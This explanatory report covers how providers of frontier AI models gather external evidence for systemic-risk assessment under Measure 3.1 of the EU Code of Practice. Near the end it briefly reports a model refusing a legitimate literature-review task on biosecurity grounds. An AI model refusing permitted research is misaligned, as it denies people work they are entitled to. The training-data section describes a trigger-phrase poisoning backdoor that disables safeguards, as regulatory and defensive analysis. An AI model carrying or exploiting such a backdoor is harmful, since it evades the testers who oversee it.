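# Model-independent evidence gathering for systemic risk analysis under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

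## The AI Act's systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice

Model-independent evidence gathering means collecting information about an AI model's dangers from sources other than tests of that model, such as research literature, records of past incidents, the abilities of rival models, forecasts, experts and people affected by AI. In the European Union, it is part of the risk assessment that developers of the most capable models carry out before release. The EU's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, obliges these developers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" but says little about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 provides a method. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines model-independent information as information "not tied to a specific model" that can inform risk assessment and mitigation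 across several models. A shorter name is external evidence, which also covers what a developer learns about other companies' models.

### When a model counts as posing systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act, as paraphrased by the compliance site agentliability-eu, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how its maker brings it to market. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market under its own name is a "provider" under the Act, whose duties apply to providers both inside and outside the EU.

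Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must meet documentation and copyright compliance requirements. Providers whose models pose systemic risk have further duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording of Article 51, which puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

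Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument poorly substantiated, the model stays classified as presenting systemic risk.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and pass it on.

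The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models (Article 3(64)). This standard shifts with each major release by any company, whereas the computing threshold changes only when the Commission amends it. A provider therefore needs to know something about other companies' models before it can tell whether a given risk is systemic in the legal sense.

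Article 55(1) then lists what the provider of such a model must do:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess the systemic risks that the model's development, release or use could create across the Union, look into where those risks come from, and mitigate them;
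- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The AI Act lists model evaluation and risk assessment in separate points. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but how often people will use it for that purpose and how much damage they will do depend on circumstances outside the model. A provider that only ran tests would therefore struggle to show that it had assessed the risk.

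### The legal status of the Code

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission describes it as guidance that helps providers meet their existing obligations and adds no new ones. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), led the drafting from July 2024. Three rounds of consultation drew more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. The Code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk, and it is relevant to few companies.

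Signing the Code gives providers a simpler way to prove compliance. Article 55(2) allows them to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they meet their duties until a harmonised European standard is published. Unlike compliance with such a standard, following the Code does not create a "presumption of conformity", under which the authorities start by assuming that the provider has complied. The Code's opening objectives acknowledge that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The practical benefit is still considerable, because the Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, including their voluntary commitment to gather external evidence.

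The Act has been amended once since the Code appeared, but the amendment did not change these duties. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that the obligations on general-purpose models continue to apply, although much commentary treated the regulation as a general delay. Articles 51 and 55 are unchanged. Article 56, which governs codes of practice, no longer allows the Commission to approve a code by formal act and give it general validity across the Union. The legislators explained in recital 41 of the amending regulation that codes have limited legal effect and did not need such approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which has one representative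 per member state.

In September 2026 the Commission was still offering the 10 July 2025 version of the Code, which it and the AI Board had judged adequate. The AI Office has committed to review the text at least every two years, so the first review should come by mid-2027. A revision would not automatically bind existing signatories. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), they would be invited to sign the new version and may withdraw at any time.

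### Signatories, non-signatories and dates

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The Commission had listed 28 full signatories in April. The firms no longer listed are small ones such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and no major developer has left. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach because many of them do not make models anywhere near the systemic-risk class.

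According to the lawyer Corinne Khayat, Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code's publication, that it would not sign. It was still missing from the September 2026 list of signatories. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that three major Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed either.

Companies that don't sign the Code still have the duties in Article 55. They must demonstrate compliance through "other adequate means" and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the ones in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Code is therefore likely to be a reference point even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory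 that gathered no external evidence would presumably have to explain why its assessment was adequate without it.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to providers placing new models on the market. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the rules became enforceable, with fines among the possible penalties. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Signatories work out what the commitments mean in practice through a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the Safety and Security and Copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

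### From identifying a risk to reporting on it

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. It then runs a full assessment of each model at least once before placing the model on the market, and repeats the assessment when later events undermine the conclusions. Between full assessments, it runs lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation.

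The full assessment starts with identification. The provider draws up a list of risks that could stem from the model, considers their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. External evidence already plays a part at this stage, because the Code requires the provider to take it into account when compiling the list. Whatever that exercise turns up, Samwald and colleagues specify four risks that every signatory must include:

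- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by lowering the barriers for people who want to acquire them.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
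- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

For each identified risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then carries out a risk analysis, which the Code divides into five elements. The provider gathers model-independent information under Measure 3.1. It conducts model evaluations, which range from question sets and benchmarks to red-teaming (attacking the model as an adversary would) and studies of how much the model helps human users. It models the risk by tracing how the model could lead to harm. It estimates the probability and severity of that harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Finally, it monitors the model after release. The elements may overlap, and a provider may have to return to one after working on another. For example, it might design a new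 test after reading an incident report, or go back to the literature after a surprising test result.

The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define systemic risk tiers in advance. These are measurable levels of model capability, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to judge acceptability, and it must apply a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to show the model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that attackers get around.

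This step is in some tension with the previous one. Risk estimation requires the probability and severity of harm, which depend heavily on the outside world, while the tiers are based primarily on capability, which a provider can measure in its own laboratory. The Code allows but does not require providers to include risk estimates in their tiers, though the acceptance decision must take into account the information gathered during identification and analysis. How much external evidence influences that decision therefore depends a good deal on how each provider designs its criteria.

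If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must withhold or restrict the model as necessary and add safety or security mitigations, such as input and output filters or access limited to vetted users. It must then repeat risk identification, risk analysis and the acceptance decision before proceeding.

The provider sets out the outcome in a Model Report, which it normally submits to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the provider must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Providers generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the justification no longer holds. Those grounds can include a serious incident or near miss involving another company's similar model.

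### A running case: does a new model make large-scale cyberattacks more likely?

A hypothetical provider has signed the Code and is about to release a new model. Cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, so the provider has to assess it. Its testers give the model practice networks to break into and software with known flaws to exploit, and the model does clearly better than its predecessor. The provider has to say whether releasing the new model raises the risk of large-scale attacks in Europe, for instance on hospitals and power grids.

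A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the tests leave open. The number of additional successful attacks in a year is roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀),

where N is the number of serious attempts, p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the new model's help, and p₀ is the chance that it succeeds with the best tools attackers would otherwise have. Suppose the tests point to a p₁ of 20%, and that attackers without AI help would succeed 10% of the time. With 100 attempts a year, the model adds 10 successful attacks. With 1,000 attempts it adds 100, although the test results are exactly the same. Now suppose a rival model that anyone can download already lifts attackers to 18%. The addition falls to 2 attacks per 100 attempts. The formula is crude (a new tool may itself draw in more attackers, so N would not stay fixed), but it separates what the provider can measure on its own premises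 from what it has to find out elsewhere.

The number of attempted attacks depends on how many people want to mount them, what skills and money they have, and what they stand to gain. The Code's appendix on sources of systemic risk lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors under the balance between offence and defence. An estimate can draw on criminal records, threat reports and interviews with security specialists, but not on benchmarks.

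Defences affect p₁ itself. A success rate measured on a practice network applies to real networks only as far as they resemble it. A hospital running old, unpatched software may be easier to enter than anything in the test suite, while a bank with a large security team may be much harder. The same appendix accordingly lists the vulnerability of the environment the model might affect. Defenders may also use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them, which would bring the success rate back down, though probably faster in some places than in others.

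The rival tools available to attackers determine p₀. The provider can estimate part of the difference with a human uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. The accuracy of the comparison depends on how closely the second group's tools match those of real attackers. If the second group gets a search engine while real attackers already use a capable downloadable model, the study will overstate what the new release adds. It could also understate the addition if the second group has tools that real attackers lack.

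The provider still needs to test the model, because information about attackers cannot show what an unreleased model can do. Monitoring after release will eventually show how people misuse it, but the provider has to make its first decision before that data exists. It therefore has to rely on evidence from outside its own tests to assess the number of attackers, the state of defences and the tools already in circulation.

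## What Measure 3.1 requires providers to gather

Measure 3.1 of the Code contains the commitment to look beyond tests of the model itself. It consists of two sentences and a list. In the first sentence, signatories commit that they "will gather" model-independent information relevant to the systemic risk. In the second, they commit to search for it with a breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk", using methods "such as" the eight below, which Samwald and colleagues join with "and/or":

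1. web searches, for example with open-source intelligence methods (the systematic collection and analysis of publicly available information);
2. literature reviews;
3. market analyses, for example of what other models on the market can do;
4. reviews of training data, for example for signs of poisoning or tampering;
5. reviews and analysis of historical incident data and incident databases;
6. forecasts of general trends, for example in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data availability and energy use;
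7. expert interviews or panels;
8. interviews with lay people, surveys, community consultations or other participatory research, for example into how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

### Binding words and examples

Measure 3.1 requires that signatories "will search for and gather" information, so they can't simply wait for it to arrive or skip the work because their own tests look reassuring. They must do this for each systemic risk they have identified, because Commitment 3 requires every element of the analysis to be carried out for each one. A provider that assesses both cyber offence and harmful manipulation needs evidence relevant to each, although one source may serve for both.

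The list of methods, however, is only illustrative. Measure 3.1 introduces it with "such as", which the Code's glossary does not define, rather than "including", which the glossary says introduces the minimum set of items required. Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after release, gives its examples more force by requiring signatories to "take into account the exemplary methods". Measure 3.1 has no such requirement, so it does not oblige a provider to go through the list and explain each omission. The "and/or" allows any combination of methods, and "such as" allows methods that are not on the list.

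The word "appropriate" is difficult to interpret. Samwald and colleagues define it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider can therefore choose its methods, but it cannot decide that very little evidence is enough.

For this measure, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) proposed a performance indicator that counted the forms of model-independent evidence a Model Report used for the highest risk tier, with a target average of two. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the performance indicators for all measures and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. A provider today therefore can't treat two forms of evidence as a safe minimum. However, the removal does not show that the drafters wanted more than two, since it was not specific to this measure.

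### The narrow reading

On a narrow reading, a provider complies if it makes any reasonable selection of methods and applies them with care. The main argument for this reading is the wording of the list, but the neighbouring measures also support it because they set more demanding standards. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation. For evaluations, an appendix adds detailed standards of rigour, such as giving testers at least 20 business days in most cases. Measure 3.1 has no appendix and does not mention the state of the art.

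In recital (c), on proportionality, signatories recognise that the degree of scrutiny should match the risk and that they need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. A provider that reviewed the research on AI-assisted hacking for one model could therefore reuse much of that work for the next. Recital (h) adds that small and medium-sized companies should have simplified ways to comply where proportionate.

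Measure 3.1 offers no specific relief to small companies. Elsewhere, the Code offers them possible support from the AI Office for post-market monitoring, less detailed Model Reports and simpler rules on who is responsible for risk. Under Measure 3.1, a provider of any size can argue that a modest search was appropriate for its model's risks.

Another consideration is legal certainty, which the European Commission presents as one of the benefits of signing the Code. A duty to search every source that might matter has no obvious end, and a provider could discover that it had fallen short only after an incident revealed a source it had missed.

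### The demanding reading

On a demanding reading, the provider may choose its methods but must search every source likely to change its judgment. This reading relies on the word "necessary" in the definition of "appropriate". For example, if a provider has good reason to think that incident records would move its estimate of a risk from "moderate" to "critical", a search that leaves them out is not adequate for assessing that risk, however thorough the literature review was.

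Several recitals support this view. In recital (i), signatories accept that the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk governs how every measure is interpreted, and that interpreting measures by their purpose is "particularly important" because AI develops so quickly. In recital (a), they recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. Measure 3.1 does not mention the state of the art, but it does use the word "appropriate", so recital (a) partly makes up for the omission, though "often" leaves room for exceptions.

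Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data are too limited or too poor in quality for a complete assessment. It concludes that providers should take into account extrapolations of current adoption rates and research and development trends when identifying risks. This comes close to making forecasting, one of the eight methods, compulsory at that stage, but a recital only guides how the commitments are interpreted and does not add a new one.

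The demanding reading would also burden few companies if the drafters' assumption holds. The Chairs and Vice-Chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. Companies at the frontier can afford a wide search. The Chairs also warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If their providers all had to follow the chapter, the case for a lighter duty would be stronger.

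### Choosing between the readings

This kind of ambiguity is common in the field. Christoph Winter, the general editor of a legal commentary on the EU's general-purpose AI rules, said in an Institute for Law & AI blog post that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a comparison of AI rules across jurisdictions, criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its high-level requirements into a working risk management system. The Chairs asked the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply.

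A report on another part of the Code gives some idea of how to settle such questions. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published under the name of DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, concerns Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company manages systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the provision's purpose. It also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that EU law should be interpreted so that it has practical effect.

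Measure 3.1 is probably best read as letting providers choose their methods but requiring them to be able to defend the gaps. The ordinary meaning of "such as" favours a free choice of methods. Purpose and *effet utile* favour a minimum standard for the result, because the measure would require almost nothing if a provider could comply with a single web search, which is a listed method. Proportionality limits how far the search has to go. A reasonable test for a gap is whether a competent assessor would have expected the missing source to change the risk estimate, the design of the tests or the decision to release, and whether consulting it would have been disproportionate to the risk. Under the second draft, the depth of evidence collection should similarly be proportional to the risk tier and to the uncertainty about how much risk the model adds. The final text does not repeat this, but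 it is still sensible guidance.

Suppose the provider assessing cyber offence reviews the literature on AI-assisted hacking and analyses the rival models that attackers can already download. This would probably satisfy the narrow reading, because both methods are listed and relevant. They help to estimate p₀, the chance that an attack succeeds without the new model, but are much less useful for estimating N, the number of serious attempts, which made a tenfold difference in the earlier calculation. Incident records or interviews with security staff at hospitals and power companies could narrow the estimate of N, so the demanding reading would require the provider to use at least one of these sources.

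Under either reading, providers would not normally have to survey the general public about cyberattacks, because the results would be unlikely to change the estimate. For harmful manipulation, however, a public survey could be one of the most useful methods on the list.

### Whether information about a rival model is "model-independent"

The glossary's phrase "not tied to a specific model" does not fit every item on the list. It usually fits literature reviews, trend forecasts and expert panels, but often not market analyses. For example, a provider might learn from a market analysis that a particular downloadable model can find flaws in hospital software, which is information about a specific model. Many entries in incident databases are also tied to specific models.

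One way to reconcile the two is to take "a specific model" to mean the model under assessment. Facts about a rival's product are then independent of the provider's own model and can inform the assessment of everything the provider releases while the rival product is available. This case fits better under the second draft's definition, which covered evidence that a provider can collect "without having access to a specific model". A provider can read a competitor's published test results without access to the competitor's model.

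Measure 2.1, on identifying risks, complicates this further by listing model-independent information and "relevant information about the model and similar models" as separate points. Information about a capable rival model could fall under both. This has little effect on risk identification, because the provider has to take both kinds of information into account. It might matter for the design of model evaluations, where the Code refers only to information gathered under Measure 3.1. The sensible solution is to follow the list in Measure 3.1, since it expressly mentions other models on the market and the glossary entry refers readers to that measure. A provider would therefore have a poor argument for ignoring a rival model's abilities when designing its tests on the ground that they were not strictly "model-independent".

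These uses of information about rivals are separate from the Code's rules on "safe reference models", which let a provider do less work on a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

### Reviews of training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An attacker might publish many web pages that pair a rare phrase with harmful instructions, hoping that a developer will collect them and the trained model will drop its safeguards whenever someone types the phrase. An insider could also alter the data after collection. A reviewer would look for traces of either kind of tampering, such as files that no longer match the version collected, sources of unknown origin, clusters of nearly identical documents, or an odd phrase that keeps appearing next to the same kind of answer.

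Such a review can find problems that model evaluations miss. In the cyber case, a hidden phrase might switch off the model's refusal to write attack code. Testers who did not know the phrase would probably never type it, so they would conclude that the safeguards worked. But a review that finds nothing is only weak reassurance, because people can read only a tiny part of the data behind a large model, and carefully written poisoned data may look like ordinary text.

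Training data is an odd item on a list of model-independent sources because it is about as closely tied to a specific model as information can be. Unlike the other items, it is also usually closed to outsiders, so even the shorter name "external evidence" suits it badly. The second draft's list covered literature reviews, market analyses, incident data, forecasts and participatory methods. The drafters later added training data, web searches and expert interviews.

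Including the review of training data has two possible justifications. Providers often train several models on much of the same data, so evidence of poisoning in a shared collection could inform the assessment of all of them. A provider can also inspect the data before the model exists, so the review is not a test of the model. Neither justification works well for data that a provider prepared for a single model, unless one reads Measure 3.1 loosely as covering everything other than testing.

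The Code also covers training data elsewhere, sometimes more strictly. Measure 5.1 lists filtering and cleaning the data as an example of a safety mitigation. Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluation teams to relevant training data where appropriate. Appendix 4.4, on insider threats, lists checking the data for signs of tampering as a way to reduce the risk of sabotage, and a signatory that skips this check must achieve the same objective in another way. A provider subject to that appendix therefore needs to protect its data whether or not it selects a data review under Measure 3.1. Models less capable than some freely downloadable model are exempt from the security commitment, so their providers may find the mention of data review in Measure 3.1 a useful reminder.

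### How the information enters the rest of the assessment

Gathering the information is the first part of the duty. Providers use it in five later or parallel steps, which the table lists with hypothetical examples from the cyber case.

| Step | What the provider must do with the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification (Measure 2.1) | Take it into account when compiling the list of possible systemic risks | Threat reports suggest a further risk, such as automated fraud on a scale that could disrupt payments |
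| Design of model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | Let it inform the design of the tests | Incident records show attackers entering hospitals through outdated software, so testers add such software to their practice networks |
| Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) | Take it into account when tracing the paths from model to harm | Interviews with grid operators reveal which intrusions could actually cut off power |
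| Risk estimation (Measure 3.4) | Take it into account when estimating probability and severity | Police data and market analyses help to estimate N and p₀ |
| Acceptance decision (Measure 4.1) | Take it into account when judging whether the risk is acceptable | Weak defences in many hospitals lead the provider to restrict access to the model |

Only the first two steps cite Measure 3.1 by number. The other three include it through broader references to everything the provider has gathered during risk identification and analysis. This makes little practical difference because Measure 3.1 is part of that analysis. More importantly, the Code requires a provider to "take into account" the evidence but does not specify how much weight to give it. A provider can therefore comply if it reads an alarming forecast and rejects it for good reasons, but not if it files the forecast away unread.

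External evidence has to inform the tests, so the provider must gather at least some of it before testing begins. A literature review written afterwards for the Model Report would come too late for this purpose.

Measure 3.1 covers information relevant to a systemic risk that the provider has already identified, yet Measure 2.1 requires the provider to use this information to identify the risks. In practice, the provider needs to search broadly for what might go wrong, then search more deeply on each risk that remains. The need for a broad search is also a reason against a very narrow selection of methods, since a provider that looks only for evidence about risks it already has in mind is unlikely to discover others.

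### Differences from post-market monitoring and incident tracking

Two other measures use some of the same sources. One is post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5, which collects information about the provider's own model once it is on the market. The suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering rewards for reporting bugs, analysing usage logs, talking with affected people, and watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. The main purpose is to find out whether the risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update.

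Measure 9.1 requires Signatories to look for serious incidents involving their models. They must consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5 and review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must then document the incidents they find and report them to the AI Office, in some cases within days.

The Code places historical incident data under Measure 3.1, user feedback under post-market monitoring, and incident reporting under Commitment 9. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article on how the Code applies to AI agents, instead describes incident reporting and user feedback as kinds of model-independent information. The Code's second draft also mixed the categories by making the collection of model-independent evidence part of post-deployment monitoring, but the final text of Measure 3.5 no longer does this.

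A news report that criminals used a rival's AI model to break into a hospital is evidence under Measure 3.1 about how attackers behave and which defences fail. If the criminals used the provider's own model, the same report may start the deadline period for notifying the AI Office. A provider can sensibly run one search for both purposes, but it has to check the results separately for each. A team that looks only for incidents involving its own model will discard reports about rivals' models, which may be the most useful evidence available before a new model's release.

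The separation leaves a gap after release. Measure 1.2, which sets out the lighter checks between full assessments, does not mention gathering model-independent information, so a provider could argue that it need not repeat its literature search or market analysis until the next full assessment. But some events that require an earlier update happen outside the company, such as a near miss involving a similar model or a development that makes past test results a poor guide to the real world. A provider that stopped gathering model-independent information would probably learn of such events late.

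## Literature reviews and open-source searches

Web searches and literature reviews come first on Measure 3.1's list, and most of the other methods depend on them to some degree, since even an expert panel needs background reading. Their thoroughness can vary widely. A provider could read the first page of search engine results, or spend months on a systematic review of the kind used in medical research, in which every step follows a written plan.

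The main weakness of an informal search is that nobody can tell what it missed. Search engines rank popular pages first, and people tend to click on what they are already inclined to believe and stop when they have had enough. A colleague who repeated the search a week later would probably find different documents. A provider that relied on such a search would find it hard to justify the gaps to the AI Office.

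### How to make a review that others can check

In the cyber case, a defensible review might go as follows:

1. The reviewers write down a question before they start reading. "Is AI dangerous for cybersecurity?" is too vague. "How often does an attacker with little training get into a hospital network using the AI tools already available?" is better, because an answer would help to estimate p₀.
2. They choose their sources and search terms and keep a record of both. The sources might be research databases, preprint servers, security conferences and the websites of government AI institutes. The terms need to cover synonyms, since one author's "penetration testing" is another's "autonomous exploitation".
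3. They set inclusion rules, for example that a study must date from 2025 or later and must measure success against a realistic network. Fixing the rules early makes it harder to drop an inconvenient study later.
4. Two people screen the titles and abstracts separately, then the full texts, and note why they rejected each item.
5. They appraise each remaining study: which model the researchers used, how many people took part, how they formed the comparison group and who paid.
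6. They synthesise the results. If several studies measured the same thing, they can calculate a pooled average. Otherwise they explain in writing why the results differ.
7. They apply a stopping rule that they agreed in advance, such as ending the search after 200 further records in a row turn up nothing relevant.
8. They set a date for renewing the review and name events that would bring it forward, such as the release of a much stronger downloadable model.

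A provider with only a few weeks between training and release will be tempted to take shortcuts that may change a review's results. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* simulates shortcuts such as searching only PubMed, the main index of medical research. Searching a single source would probably do more damage in AI, where the evidence is scattered across preprint servers, company websites and government reports. Starting early is a better way to save time. The question above doesn't mention the new model, so the provider can answer it before the model exists.

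### What open-source intelligence adds

Much of what a provider needs to know about attackers never appears in a research paper. Open-source intelligence can supply some of it from criminal forums, code repositories, malware samples, vulnerability notices and company announcements. Unlike ordinary browsers of this material, analysts save a dated copy of each page, trace each claim back to whoever made it first, look for confirmation from someone unconnected to that person, and ask what the person stood to gain.

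In the cyber case, forum posts could show which AI tools criminals pay for. This is relevant to p₀ and perhaps to N, the number of serious attempts. But the evidence is skewed because sellers exaggerate and the most careful attackers post nothing. Records of past incidents are also incomplete.

Regular scans can also pick up developments that researchers have not documented and that a search of the scientific literature alone could easily miss. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), which tracks AI in biology, noted that the company Isomorphic Labs had announced large performance gains in drug design and attributed them to data and methods it has not made public. Outsiders cannot check the gains from the announcement alone.

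### Estimating how much a search has missed

Reviewers can use two independent searches to estimate how many relevant items both searches missed. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from the study of animal populations. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in that batch indicates how much of the whole population they caught the first time. *Roles for librarians in systematic reviews* records that librarians have used the technique for systematic reviews.

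Suppose one reviewer searches databases by keyword and finds 60 relevant items. A colleague works separately, following the reference lists of known papers, and finds 50. Their lists have 40 items in common. The keyword search therefore caught 40 of the colleague's 50 items, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of everything that exists, its 60 items are 80% of the total, which must be 75. In general,

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m,

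where N is now the total number of relevant items (not the number of attacks), n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found, and m is the overlap. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different items, so the reviewers have missed about 5.

*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a slightly different version, Chapman's formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. It gives 74.9 here, so the choice of formula hardly matters. Chance matters more, because the usual 95% margin of error extends to a total of about 81. The reviewers may therefore have missed anywhere from zero to 11 items.

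The method also relies on assumptions. *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists*, which used the method to count bicycle crashes, lists four: the population does not change, the marks stay readable, the samples are independent, and every member of the population has the same chance of capture. In a literature review, the marks are readable if reviewers can recognise the same study on both lists, which can be hard when a preprint later appears under a new title.

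Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because well-known papers turn up in every search. If there are really 100 relevant items, independent searches of this size would share about 30, but searches that both tend to find famous papers might share 40. The formula would still give 75, and the reviewers would believe they had missed 5 items when they had missed 30. The estimate can also be too high. If one search concentrates on academic papers and the other on government reports, the overlap may be only 20, and the formula gives 150. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, since shared blind spots are probably more common. The estimate also leaves out documents that no search could find.

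Statistical models can adjust for some of these problems, but the estimate then depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues applied two models to the same pair of medical reviews and got estimates of 82 and 140 missing articles from one model, and 127 and 188 from the other. A large estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a small one is only weak evidence that few articles are missing.

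Using different search methods over the same material makes the searches more independent. For example, in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) had a language model screen the records in a medical database directly instead of filtering them by keyword.

### How accurate AI-assisted reviewing is

Most research on AI-assisted reviewing concerns screening, and most of it comes from medicine. The two main measures of screening performance are sensitivity, the share of relevant studies the model keeps, and specificity, the share of irrelevant studies it discards. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) tested 515 prompts with open models from the Llama and Mistral families against four published reviews. Sensitivity averaged 83.6% and specificity 36.6%, so the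 models lost about one in six relevant studies and still kept most of the irrelevant ones. The prompts with the best overall balance would have cut the screening work by more than a third, but they kept only 72.2% of the relevant studies.

Results improve when researchers prompt the model to keep anything doubtful. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2025) found that small models kept every study that belonged in the final reviews, but also many that did not. For a safety review, keeping too many papers is usually better than missing some, because a person can reject an irrelevant paper in a minute but will never see one that the model has discarded.

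These figures probably understate what current models can do. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that most published studies of AI screening tested models that are now outdated. A small test from September 2026 gives some idea of how well newer models can write a whole review. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded reports that several models had researched and written on a laboratory technique. The best two reports, both from open-weight models, scored 85%. Claude Opus 5's report scored 75%, partly because it overlooked inconsistencies in one of its sources. The models took between 3 and 27 minutes. The test used one question and one judge, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on other subjects.

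Claude Opus 5.5 refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Safeguards against misuse can thus obstruct the research that a risk assessment needs. A provider may have an internal version of its model without those safeguards, while an outside reviewer may have to switch to an open-weight model.

People still need to check the model's work. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) tested one arrangement in orthopaedics, in which GPT-5 screened full texts alongside two human reviewers. People can also check a random sample of the records the model rejects. If it rejects 5,000 records and people find 2 relevant ones in a sample of 200, the rejected records probably include about 50 relevant ones.

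### Why evidence about AI is hard to review

AI researchers usually publish their work first as preprints, before any journal has reviewed it, and many never submit it to a journal. A literature review that excluded preprints would miss most of the recent evidence, but anyone who includes them has to check their quality themselves. They should also note which version they used, because authors revise their figures.

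Companies also write much of the literature about their own products. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks and reported both the progress of OpenAI's own models and where they still fall short. Reviewers can hardly exclude such work, since a developer is often the only one with early access to a model, but they can record who designed the test and who chose the comparisons. The direction of any bias is not obvious, because a company has a commercial reason to present its model as good at laboratory work and a regulatory reason to present it as harmless.

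Null results are less likely to be published than striking ones, so the literature may overstate how much AI helps attackers. But companies might also withhold alarming results. Preregistration helps with both problems. Researchers announce a study and its main outcome before they see the data, so reviewers can look for studies that were announced but never reported.

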